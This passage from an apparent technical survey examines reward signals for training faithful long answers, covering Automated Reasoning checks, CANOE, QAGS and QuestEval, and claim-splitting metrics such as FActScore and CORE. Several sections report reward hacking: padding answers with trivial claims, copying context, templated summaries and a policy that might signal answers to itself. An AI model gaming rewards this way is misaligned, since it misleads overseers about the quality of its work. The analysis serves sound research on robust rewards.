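2. A person can review the rules and correct them, though this step is optional.
3. Three language models separately translate the question and the answer into premises and a conclusion.
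4. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree, or the system reports that the text is ambiguous.
5. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows and the answer is valid.

The solver is very good at step 5. In the researchers' example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough.

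The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer. Taking 40% off $37.50 leaves $22.50, the processing fee raises that to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. The solver found the exception, which is to use credits. The discount is then smaller and the fee comes to $38.125, but $15 of that can be paid with credits that cost only $9. The visitor spends $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after it, which leaves six cents. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

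In the research paper on AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, An and colleagues tested 563 question-answer pairs three times each, with rules that nobody had reviewed. Over the three runs, the system approved 10 of 558 incorrect answers, but only 169 of 1,131 correct ones. Its recall was 14.9%, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. By contrast, the company's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%.

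The figure near 99% in the paper is for soundness, defined as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrongful approvals. The system scored 99.4%, but a program that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards withholding approval. They defend the choice because a chatbot that wrongly promises a refund does real damage, while a correct answer that fails the check can be revised or passed to a member of staff. The most accurate alternative they tested was right 83.8% of the time but approved 118 of the 558 incorrect answers. The trade-off may be sensible for a company that fears wrongful promises, but it means that the system's refusal to approve an answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

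The system failed to approve many correct answers because it required three translations to agree. With a single translation, it approved 317 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. Requiring agreement blocked 17 of those incorrect answers, but also 148 of the correct ones, nearly half of them.

Some errors in translating text into a formal language are trivial. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated terms, so a rule about people who like cats will not apply to Anna, who likes cats. More careful translation could prevent this error, but it can't remove ambiguity from the source. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a sentence may have two different faithful translations.

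An and colleagues ran into this problem with an airline's refund policy. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but it does not make clear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway, so someone had to decide. After several hours of such decisions and other corrections, wrongful approvals in a set of 62 tests fell from two to none, and recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. About two-thirds of the tests were used in making the corrections, so some of the improvement may reflect tuning to the tests.

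Amrollahi and colleagues tried to catch bad translations automatically. A language model translates a legal rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. If a solver finds that the two formulas differ, some meaning has changed. On 227 rules from two Texas legal codes, an entailment model measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning for rules that failed this test as for those that passed.

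Agreement between the two formulas doesn't prove that the translation is right. Suppose the first step turns "Children under twelve enter free" into "age ≤ 12". Translating that back into English gives "Children up to and including twelve enter free", which becomes "age ≤ 12" again. The formulas match, but both wrongly include twelve-year-olds.

A translator can also correct errors in the text it is supposed to translate. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked a GPT-6 model to translate this argument into Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorization. If a translator corrected an unfaithful answer in the same way, the solver would approve a statement that was not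 in the answer.

The last gap is text that the formal vocabulary doesn't cover. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The system may mark this as valid if it has no variable for whether a note is fake. This is a serious weakness for checking faithfulness, because unfaithful answers often add information that isn't in the source, as the news summaries in Maynez and colleagues' study did. AWS also advises customers to supply documents with unambiguous rules, which excludes most news articles and many court judgments.

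A reward from such a system would not be strictly rule-based, because language models do the translating. It would also be a poor reward at the recall An and colleagues measured. Suppose a policy writes eight correct answers to one question, and each has an independent 14.9% chance of approval. The system would approve none of the answers in just over a quarter of such groups, and the policy would learn nothing from them. In nearly all the others, training would favour some correct answers over equally correct ones because three translators happened to agree on their wording.

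## Rewarding a long answer by whether it leads to the right short answer

CANOE, a method Si and colleagues published in May 2025, has a model write both a short and a long answer to a question about a document. A rule checks the short answer. The long answer gets a reward if the model can still answer the question correctly when it reads the long answer instead of the document. This training needs no human labels, and it made long answers more faithful. But the test covers only one fact, so a long answer can pass even if other claims in it are made up.

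### Questions with known answers

The training questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). Si and colleagues collected 30,762 triples about popular subjects and had GPT-4o write passages and questions from them, with the last item in each triple as the correct answer. They made 10,000 questions with four kinds of context.

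| Context | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find an answer that the passage states |
| Reasoning required | 2,000 | Link two to four facts |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Find the relevant passage among up to three, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Give the passage's answer although it is false |

For the counterfactual half, GPT-4o first replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong one. For example, if a passage gave Super Mario's country of origin as South Korea, "South Korea" would be the right answer.

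### The three rewards

For each question, the policy writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words, with separate tags around each part. Let c be the context, q the question, a the correct answer and L the long answer. Let short(t, q) be the short answer the model gives to q after reading text t. The rewards are:

R_accuracy = 1 if short(c, q) = a, otherwise 0

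R_proxy = 1 if short(L, q) = a, otherwise 0

R_format = 1 if the tags are correct, otherwise 0

R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

Suppose the long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan." The model then reads this sentence without the original passage, and the proxy reward is 1 if the model answers "Japan".

Si and colleagues call all three rewards rule-based, but the proxy reward is strictly a hybrid. A language model reads the long answer and gives a short one, which an exact-match rule then checks. That model is the policy itself, so it changes during training.

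The long and short answers have separate rewards, but GRPO sums them and gives each of the seven outputs it samples per question a single advantage. An output with a correct short answer and a useless long one therefore gets the same advantage as an output with a useful long answer and a wrong short one. The format reward soon stops mattering because almost every output earns it. At the end of training, the Llama 3 8B version earned the format reward 99.4% of the time, the accuracy reward 70.3% and the proxy reward 66.1%.

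### What improved

Si and colleagues tested the model's long answers on news summarization (XSum), sentence simplification (WikiLarge) and answering questions in two or three sentences from a passage (CLAPNQ). They measured faithfulness with a checker, MiniCheck, and counted an answer as faithful only if MiniCheck found support for every statement. The training reward didn't use a checker, but the evaluation did, so any kinds of error that MiniCheck misses affect these results.

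The table shows the percentage of faithful answers. The first four columns are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on CANOE's 10,000 short answers, and SCOPE is a rival method, for which the researchers used 10,000 XSum training examples.

| Test set | Before training | Fine-tuned | SCOPE | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 64.2 | 62.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
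| WikiLarge | 77.1 | 74.2 | 80.3 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| CLAPNQ | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE gained between 6 and 10 points without training on any summaries, and it beat SCOPE even on XSum. Fine-tuning on the same data made the model slightly worse, so the data alone can't explain the improvement. Three doctoral students also compared 90 pairs of long outputs and found fewer unfaithful statements in CANOE's. The sample is small, but the comparison doesn't depend on MiniCheck.

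Short answers improved more. On ConFiQA, whose passages contradict common knowledge, the share of replies containing the passage's answer rose from 58.2% to 80.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model's largest gain was on FiQA, which asks the same questions with true passages, where exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%. That gain overstates the improvement in correctness, because the original model had often given the right answer in too many words to match exactly. The share of replies containing the correct answer rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%.

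According to the paper's abstract, CANOE outperforms GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. The 8-billion-parameter CANOE model does have a higher average across eight scores, but five of those are for short answers, and GPT-4o was more faithful on all three long-answer sets. The rival models also date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison doesn't show how CANOE would perform against current ones.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with plain GRPO, rewarding only short answers. It learned to copy a few words from the context whatever the task. Asked to summarize an article about friends who rescued a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o scored the quality of long outputs at 64.3 before training, 23.5 after plain GRPO and 79.7 after the full method. Si and colleagues give no MiniCheck score for the plain version because the copied fragments made the measure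 meaningless.

The plain version neither wrote a long answer during training nor received the proxy reward, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The paper doesn't report a third run with the long answer but without the proxy reward, which would have separated them. Asking for full sentences may therefore account for much of the difference in quality.

### A right answer from an unfaithful text

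According to Si and colleagues, a long answer that leads the model to the correct short answer must be faithful to the context. This holds at most for the fact that the short answer states. Suppose the model writes, "Super Mario originated from Japan, where a toy company first sketched him in 1962," and the passage mentions neither the company nor the date. The model will still answer "Japan" when it reads this, so the long answer gets the full proxy reward. Another answer in the group that gives only the country gets the same reward, so the proxy reward does not favor the answer without the unsupported details.

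The reader may also answer from memory. "Super Mario is a famous video game character" doesn't mention a country, but a model that knows the character will probably still answer "Japan". Si and colleagues guard against this mainly by using counterfactual contexts. If the passage gives the country as South Korea, the reader's memory is wrong, so the correct answer has to come from the long answer. When they replaced these contexts with factual ones, average faithfulness on the long-answer sets fell from 74.6% to 69.7%.

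The reader may still be able to answer the other half of the questions from memory, but GRPO limits the damage. If so, it will answer correctly after reading almost any of the seven long answers. The proxy rewards are then equal and cancel out when GRPO compares the answers, which is wasteful but mostly harmless.

A faithful long answer can also fail because the reader model relies on its own memory instead. The answer may correctly report that the passage names South Korea, but the reader still answers "Japan". Even strong models can favor memory over the text they are given. On FaithEval's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was right 96.3% of the time with no passage, but chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when the passage contradicted common knowledge.

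*MaxIM* (2026), a method for training summarizers, deals with the related problem of guessing. A reader model with fixed parameters answers multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. It gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for replying that the summary lacks the information, and −1/3 for a wrong answer. With four options, a blind guess earns (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × −1/3) = 0 on average, so the reader has no incentive to guess rather than abstain. However, a reader that remembers the answer can still score a point if it ignores the instruction to use only the summary.

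Finally, the policy can copy the whole context into the long answer. The reader then has the same information as before and will usually give the same short answer. Such a copy is faithful but useless to anyone who wanted an explanation. To prevent this, Si and colleagues tried adding a reward based on the long answer's length, but they found no significant difference in performance and left it out. The rise in quality scores suggests that wholesale copying didn't become the norm. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes models also copying when a checker supplies the reward.

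Summaries became more faithful even though the proxy reward ignores most of a long answer. Perhaps a model that learns to take one fact from the passage instead of its memory does the same for the rest of its answer. CRAFT's rules also left most of the text unchecked and had a similar effect on reasoning. The smaller gains on long answers fit this explanation, because the reward directly checked only the fact in question.

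### Two ways of questioning a summary

Researchers used questions to test summaries well before CANOE. They can measure what a summary covers by writing questions from the source and checking whether the summary answers them. They can also measure whether it is faithful by writing questions from the summary and comparing the summary's answers with the source's.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) takes the second approach with a metric called QAGS. One model writes questions about names and noun phrases in the summary. Another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the two answers. In the paper's example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try, the model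 answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the report. QAGS could catch the invented date in the Super Mario answer in the same way, by asking when the company sketched him and finding no answer in the passage. The researchers acknowledge that QAGS can't detect copying, because a summary identical to its source gets a perfect score.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared both approaches with human ratings of news summaries. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. SummaQA is an earlier metric, and the QuestEval metric combines both kinds of question.

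| Metric | Questions come from | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaQA | source | 8.3 | 26.2 |
| QAGS | summary | 20.4 | 9.1 |
| QuestEval, first half | source | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| QuestEval, second half | summary | 46.5 | 22.2 |

In both pairs, questions from the source predict relevance better, and questions from the summary predict faithfulness better. On a second set, where the summaries reworded their sources more heavily, QuestEval's two halves correlated with faithfulness at 13.9 and 32.7.

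CANOE's proxy reward belongs with the metrics that take their questions from the source, so these figures are the best available measure of how far answerability and faithfulness diverge. CANOE is stricter than QuestEval's source-based half in that it requires the correct answer, and so penalizes a long answer that names the wrong country. QuestEval's source-based half checks only whether the summary seems to contain an answer.

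Researchers soon used these metrics as rewards. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer with a reward that combined a question-answering score with word overlap with human summaries. Human raters, who did not judge faithfulness, scored the best version higher for relevance (6.80, up from 5.82) and about the same for readability.

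### Filling in the blanks

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained a summarizer without human summaries. They blanked out 15 of the most distinctive words wherever they occurred in a document, and had a second model fill the gaps with the help of the summary. The reward combined a fluency score with the share of blanks the second model filled correctly using the summary, minus the share it could fill without it. Without the summary, the second model guessed 33% of the blanks correctly on average.

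The subtraction makes scores comparable between documents, but it can't affect training because the method compares two summaries of the same document, and both scores drop by the same amount. The same would be true in GRPO.

Laban and colleagues took a more useful precaution by freezing the second model, because they worried that the two models could "coordinate and cheat" if both kept learning. CANOE lacks this protection because the policy being trained is also the reader. The policy could in principle learn to write phrases that signal an answer to itself but mean little to a person, although Si and colleagues do not report this. *Less Is More* (2025) applies a test like CANOE's to a model that shortens retrieved passages, and keeps the reader frozen.

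The Summary Loop also shows how a model can earn this sort of reward with false statements. During training, the summarizer sometimes began writing every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z", with names and keywords from the article in place of X, Y and Z. The keywords helped fill in the blanks even when no such talk had taken place. The researchers stopped this with a rule that penalized any word that appeared at the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

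Laban checked 200 of the finished model's summaries, without knowing which model had written them, and found that 24% contradicted the article. For two models trained on human summaries, the rates were 11% and 31%. All three models are old and small, so these rates are out of date, but a current model could earn the reward in the same way.

*SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history, extends the test from single words to blocks of text. A model reconstructs missing blocks from the summary, and a language-model judge scores how much of each block the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward also penalizes length. A made-up detail in the summary lowers the score only if it appears in a reconstruction.

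### Counting the facts an answer covers

CANOE needs a question with one short answer. RioRAG, a method from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works with open-ended questions and checks many facts at once. The researchers took 10,000 questions from an existing collection and discarded the human answers. The reward works like this:

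1. A search retrieves web pages for the question.
2. A language model lists the relevant key points of each page, one sentence per point.
3. A language model merges the lists into a single checklist and removes duplicates.
4. The answer's score s is the share of the checklist that it covers.
5. If the answer's length l exceeds a limit l₀, the reward shrinks to s × exp(−k((l − l₀)/τ)^m), where k, τ and m set how quickly it falls.

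Suppose an answer covers eight of ten points, so s is 0.8. With a limit of 500 words, τ = 500, k = 1 and m = 2, a 750-word answer would keep 78% of that score, or 0.62. At 1,000 words, the score would fall to 0.29.

In the terms of the opening section, coverage is a form of recall, while faithfulness depends on precision. Two answers of equal length that cover the same eight points earn the same reward, even if one also contains three invented claims. The length correction helps only indirectly, because it counts the words in invented claims and supported details the same way.

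Faithfulness did improve on RAGChecker, a benchmark for long answers from retrieved pages. RioRAG scored 58.2%, compared with 45.3% for a model only prompted with the pages and 53.1% for one trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Wang and colleagues describe this score as the proportion of correct facts that the pages support, so it mixes faithfulness with factuality. A model that takes more of its content from the pages may invent less, which would explain why a coverage reward helps.

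The length correction mattered a great deal. Without it, answers grew much longer during training while the reward hardly changed, so the researchers' term for this, "reward hacking", doesn't quite fit. More surprisingly, the shorter answers covered more, and the paper does not explain why. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers, the model recalled 72.8% of the reference facts with the correction and 56.2% without it.

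### Removing the cited sentences

Another test needs neither a correct answer nor a checklist. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by how the probability of a statement changes when the model loses the cited sentences. Let r be the statement, C the context and E the cited sentences. The reward has two parts:

Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

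The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to produce the statement. The hold is high if those sentences are enough to produce it without the rest of the context. Adding the two cancels the term for the full context and leaves log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

As a simplified example, suppose a model writes "Children under twelve enter free" and cites a sentence in the museum notice. The statement's probability is 0.5 with the full context, 0.05 without the cited sentence, and 0.4 with that sentence alone. The drop is ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 and the hold is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, so the reward, their sum, is 2.08. A citation to the café menu would score far lower, because removing the menu would hardly change the statement's probability.

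Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 77.5 across five sets of long-answer tasks. They then trained the model to prefer the better citations, and the two steps together raised the score to 79.1.

The model could also learn to exploit this reward by citing more text instead of choosing better citations, because the best citations tended to be slightly longer. The researchers countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. On one test set, precision was 77.9% before training. It rose to 82.3% after training with this correction and fell to 62.9% without it.

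SelfCite improves citations without making the statements more faithful. The first step leaves every statement unchanged, and the training pairs differ only in their citations. Its measure also would not work well as a reward for faithfulness, because it shows which sentences the model relied on, and a model can rely on a sentence and still misreport it. For example, "Patients should take the tablets with alcohol" repeats the leaflet's warning with one word missing. The model would probably be much less likely to write this if the leaflet were removed, so the leaflet would score well as a citation for a statement it contradicts.

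Some developers now use both short-answer rules and a judge of long answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a judge checks that the context supports every claim in a long answer. Because judges become less reliable as the context gets longer, the developers added separate tasks that start from a database, much as CANOE starts from Wikidata. They query the database for correct answers and the facts behind them, then turn those facts into documents and mix them with irrelevant ones. Checking the model's answers by rule trains it to find facts in long documents, but the faithfulness of long answers still depends on the judge.

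## Splitting an answer into claims

CANOE's proxy reward checks only one fact in a long answer. To cover the whole answer, developers can split it into claims, check each claim against the context and combine the verdicts into a reward.

Even a single sentence often contains too much for one verdict. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In 40% of sentences, supported and unsupported information were mixed. A single verdict on a whole answer is even coarser. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that it gives an answer with many errors the same score as an answer with one. A score that distinguishes the two gives GRPO a more informative training signal. Splitting an answer into claims also shows which parts are wrong.

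### The procedure on one answer

Suppose the context is, "The museum opened in 1931. Maria Lind designed the east wing, which opened in 2008. Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month." The model answers, "The museum opened in 1931. Maria Lind designed its east wing, which opened in 2008. It is a lovely place to spend an afternoon. Entry is free every Sunday."

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the second sentence into "Maria Lind designed its east wing" and "It opened in 2008". The other sentences contain one claim each, which makes five in total.
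2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It opened in 2008" becomes "The museum's east wing opened in 2008". Researchers call this step decontextualization.
3. Drop claims that nobody can check. "A lovely place" is an opinion, so four claims remain.
4. Verify each remaining claim against the context. Three have support, but "Entry is free every Sunday" does not.
5. Aggregate the verdicts. The usual score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, which is 3/4 or 0.75 here.

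A language model usually carries out the first three steps, so the resulting reward is not rule-based.

### From FActScore to Claimify

The best-known versions of this procedure check claims against Wikipedia or the web, so they measure factuality, but they split answers the same way a faithfulness test would.

FActScore established the method in 2023. In the human version, annotators corrected a language model's draft list of claims, and others checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these roughly meet the assumptions. A summary of a medical trial may not meet the second, since a wrong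 dose matters more than a wrong publication date.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It also adds steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. Precision alone favours answers that make few claims, so SAFE combines it with a form of recall that reaches 1 once an answer contains K supported claims. With K set at 20, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53.

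Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number", and that its relevance step sometimes removed claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It processes each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction instead of in a separate step. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

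Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, adds a test for ambiguity. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or only one field at each. If the surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence to state it clearly. Otherwise it extracts no claims from the sentence.

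The researchers used GPT-4o to run four methods on answers by Microsoft Copilot. In the table, "entailed" is the share of extracted claims that follow from the answer. "Covered" is the share of the answer's verifiable content that the claims capture, and "left out" is the share of unverifiable content that they correctly omit. DnD is another method that splits and rewrites in one step.

| Method | Claims | Entailed | Covered | Left out |
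|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the researchers agreed with most of its judgments in samples they reviewed. About one in nine of DnD's claims does not follow from the answer, so in training a policy could lose reward for something it never wrote. VeriScore misses 44% of the verifiable content, and any invented statement it misses cannot lower the score. Claimify has the best balance, but a policy might learn that its ambiguity rule also lets vague sentences escape checking.

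### Claims that change in the rewriting

In the museum example, an extractor might take "It" in "It opened in 2008" to mean the museum instead of the wing. The rewritten claim, "The museum opened in 2008", would contradict the context, and precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 although the answer had not changed. FActScore's extractor left pronouns as they were, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "His" refers to.

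Rewriting a claim can also correct an error before the claim is checked. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that measures faithfulness by checking answers against a supplied source. To avoid such corrections, HallDetect's extractor is instructed to copy claims word for word. But strict copying would leave "It opened in 2008" unchanged, and the checker would have to work out what "it" means.

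A claim can also lose a condition. Suppose a report says that a drug reduced strokes in patients over 60, and the answer says that it did so in patients under 40. If the extractor shortens this to "The drug reduced strokes", the claim passes and the error goes undetected. A lost condition can also make the system reject a true statement. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If an extractor reduces it to "John Smith supports government regulations", a web search may find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and lead the system to reject the claim.

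Keeping every condition inside the claim means that one wrong condition makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." TriQua checks the core statement and its two conditions together but scores them as three units, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, using the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average. This was a small improvement over VeriScore, which differed by 9.0 points, and over counting each claim and its conditions as one unit, which differed by 9.2.

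### Trivial pieces that raise the score

No rule determines when to stop splitting. The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that an extractor could go further and produce "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. A model may even split the same answer differently on another run.

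Where the extractor stops splitting affects the score because trivial claims are nearly always true. If it adds "The museum exists", "The museum has an east wing" and "Maria Lind is a person" to the four museum claims, precision rises from 3/4 to 6/7, or 0.86, even though the answer still gives the visitor the wrong information about free entry.

A model can exploit this by writing trivial sentences. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write uninformative biographies and, separately, repetitive ones. They then scored the results with and without CORE, a filter that selects which claims count. The table shows FActScore precision on biographies and SAFE precision on medical questions.

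| Text and filter | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, without CORE | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Biographies, with CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Medical, without CORE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Medical, with CORE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% on biographies after training on uninformative text, but only 0.7% with CORE. The researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that the score is easy to inflate, but not how quickly a policy would learn to inflate it during reinforcement learning.

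CORE first gives each claim a weight for how surprising it would be to someone who knew only such facts as "this person exists". It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim follows from another. Most of the selected claims must also follow from the original text. Suppose an answer says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1970, when the year was 1969. An extractor might produce four claims:

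- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1970.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.
- Collins was a Command Module Pilot.
- Collins was a pilot.

Plain precision is 0.75, because only the first claim is false. Each claim follows from the one above it, so CORE keeps just one, normally the most informative. Here that is the first claim, so the score is 0. This prevents the padding, but it also gives the answer no credit for naming the right mission, whereas TriQua's separate units would allow some. CORE also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, by 12 points on the medical questions, which is another reason to use it with care.

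### True claims that mislead together

An answer can be misleading even when every extracted claim is supported. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike was violent, Amy broke up with him, and she later went out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a system that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

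To test how well scoring methods detect this, the researchers built the MontageLie benchmark from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and GPT-4o mini rewrote them as a continuous story in the new order. The researchers then measured how often each method scored a correct summary above a misleading one (AUC-ROC). Guessing would score 50%.

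| Method | What it checks | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single claims | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Single claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o mini, so splitting the summary into claims probably explains why it did worse than the same model reading the whole summary. A stronger model would not help much if the extractor had already discarded the order.

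DoveScore, the researchers' own method, multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If the retelling goes outing, violence, breakup, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the order score is 1/3. If all three events are correct, the total is also 1/3, whereas plain precision would be 1. DoveScore was barely better than asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text, and on the most subtly reordered stories it did slightly worse than the best whole-text grader.

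Splitting would also lose the word "because" in the earlier example about shops going out of business after the city closed a bridge, unless the extractor made the causal link a separate claim. Some newer methods try to preserve such links. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) specifies that claims should stand alone "while maintaining any relationships between the claims". This is sensible, but it conflicts with the aim of making claims as small as possible.

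### When splitting helps

Given these failures, developers may do better to leave some statements whole. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker that Si and colleagues used to evaluate CANOE, compared checking whole claims with splitting them further. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, gave mixed results for smaller checkers, and raised the cost by a factor of two to four.

Splitting claims also reduces accuracy with more recent models. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on short claims that came with their evidence. The largest Qwen3.5 model had an F1 of 86.2% when it checked each claim whole, 85.9% with TriQua's splitting and 83.6% with VeriScore's. Splitting reduced accuracy mainly because wrongly rejecting one part was enough to reject the whole claim.

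Matching evidence to each part of a claim may matter more than splitting the claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part had its own evidence. When each part instead had the evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and F1 fell by 0.07 on another dataset. A system that checks every claim against the same context resembles the second case, unless it first finds the relevant passage for each claim.

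These experiments suggest splitting answers less finely, but they mostly concern single statements, so they don't justify judging a whole page at once. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring factuality, keeps simple sentences whole. It maps the connections between the names and things in a sentence. If these form one compact network, a language model checks the full sentence. Otherwise, the model checks the connections separately and looks for more evidence only where its verdict is uncertain. In the paper's comparison across five groups of models, this method had the best average score.

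### Turning the verdicts into one reward

The strict definition of faithfulness implies an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise. The museum answer would get 0 under this rule, but 0.75 if the reward were the share of supported claims. The choice of rule also changes which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose GRPO samples four answers of four claims each, and the checker makes no mistakes.

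| Unsupported claims | Share | Advantage | All-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reward is the share of supported claims, training makes the answer with one invented claim more likely, including the invented claim itself. The all-or-nothing rule avoids this, but the policy would then learn nothing from a group with no fully faithful answer. The share would still give a higher reward to the answers with fewer errors in such a group.

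A policy can also raise the share by adding correct claims while leaving an error in place. Four more correct claims would raise the museum answer's share from 0.75 to 0.88, even with the mistake about Sundays. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would not increase the reward.

The all-or-nothing rule is much more sensitive to a checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. A fully faithful answer with n claims then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for four claims but only 36% for 20. In a group of eight faithful answers with 20 claims each, about three would pass, and training would favour those three even though all eight are faithful. It would also favour shorter answers, because every additional claim is another chance of a wrongful rejection.

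The share is more forgiving, but it is also noisy. With the same checker, a faithful answer of 20 claims has an expected share of 0.95. If one of the claims is invented and the checker always catches it, the expected share is 0.90. Random errors give each score a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is as large as the gap between the two expected shares, so the unfaithful answer will quite often score at least as high as the faithful one.

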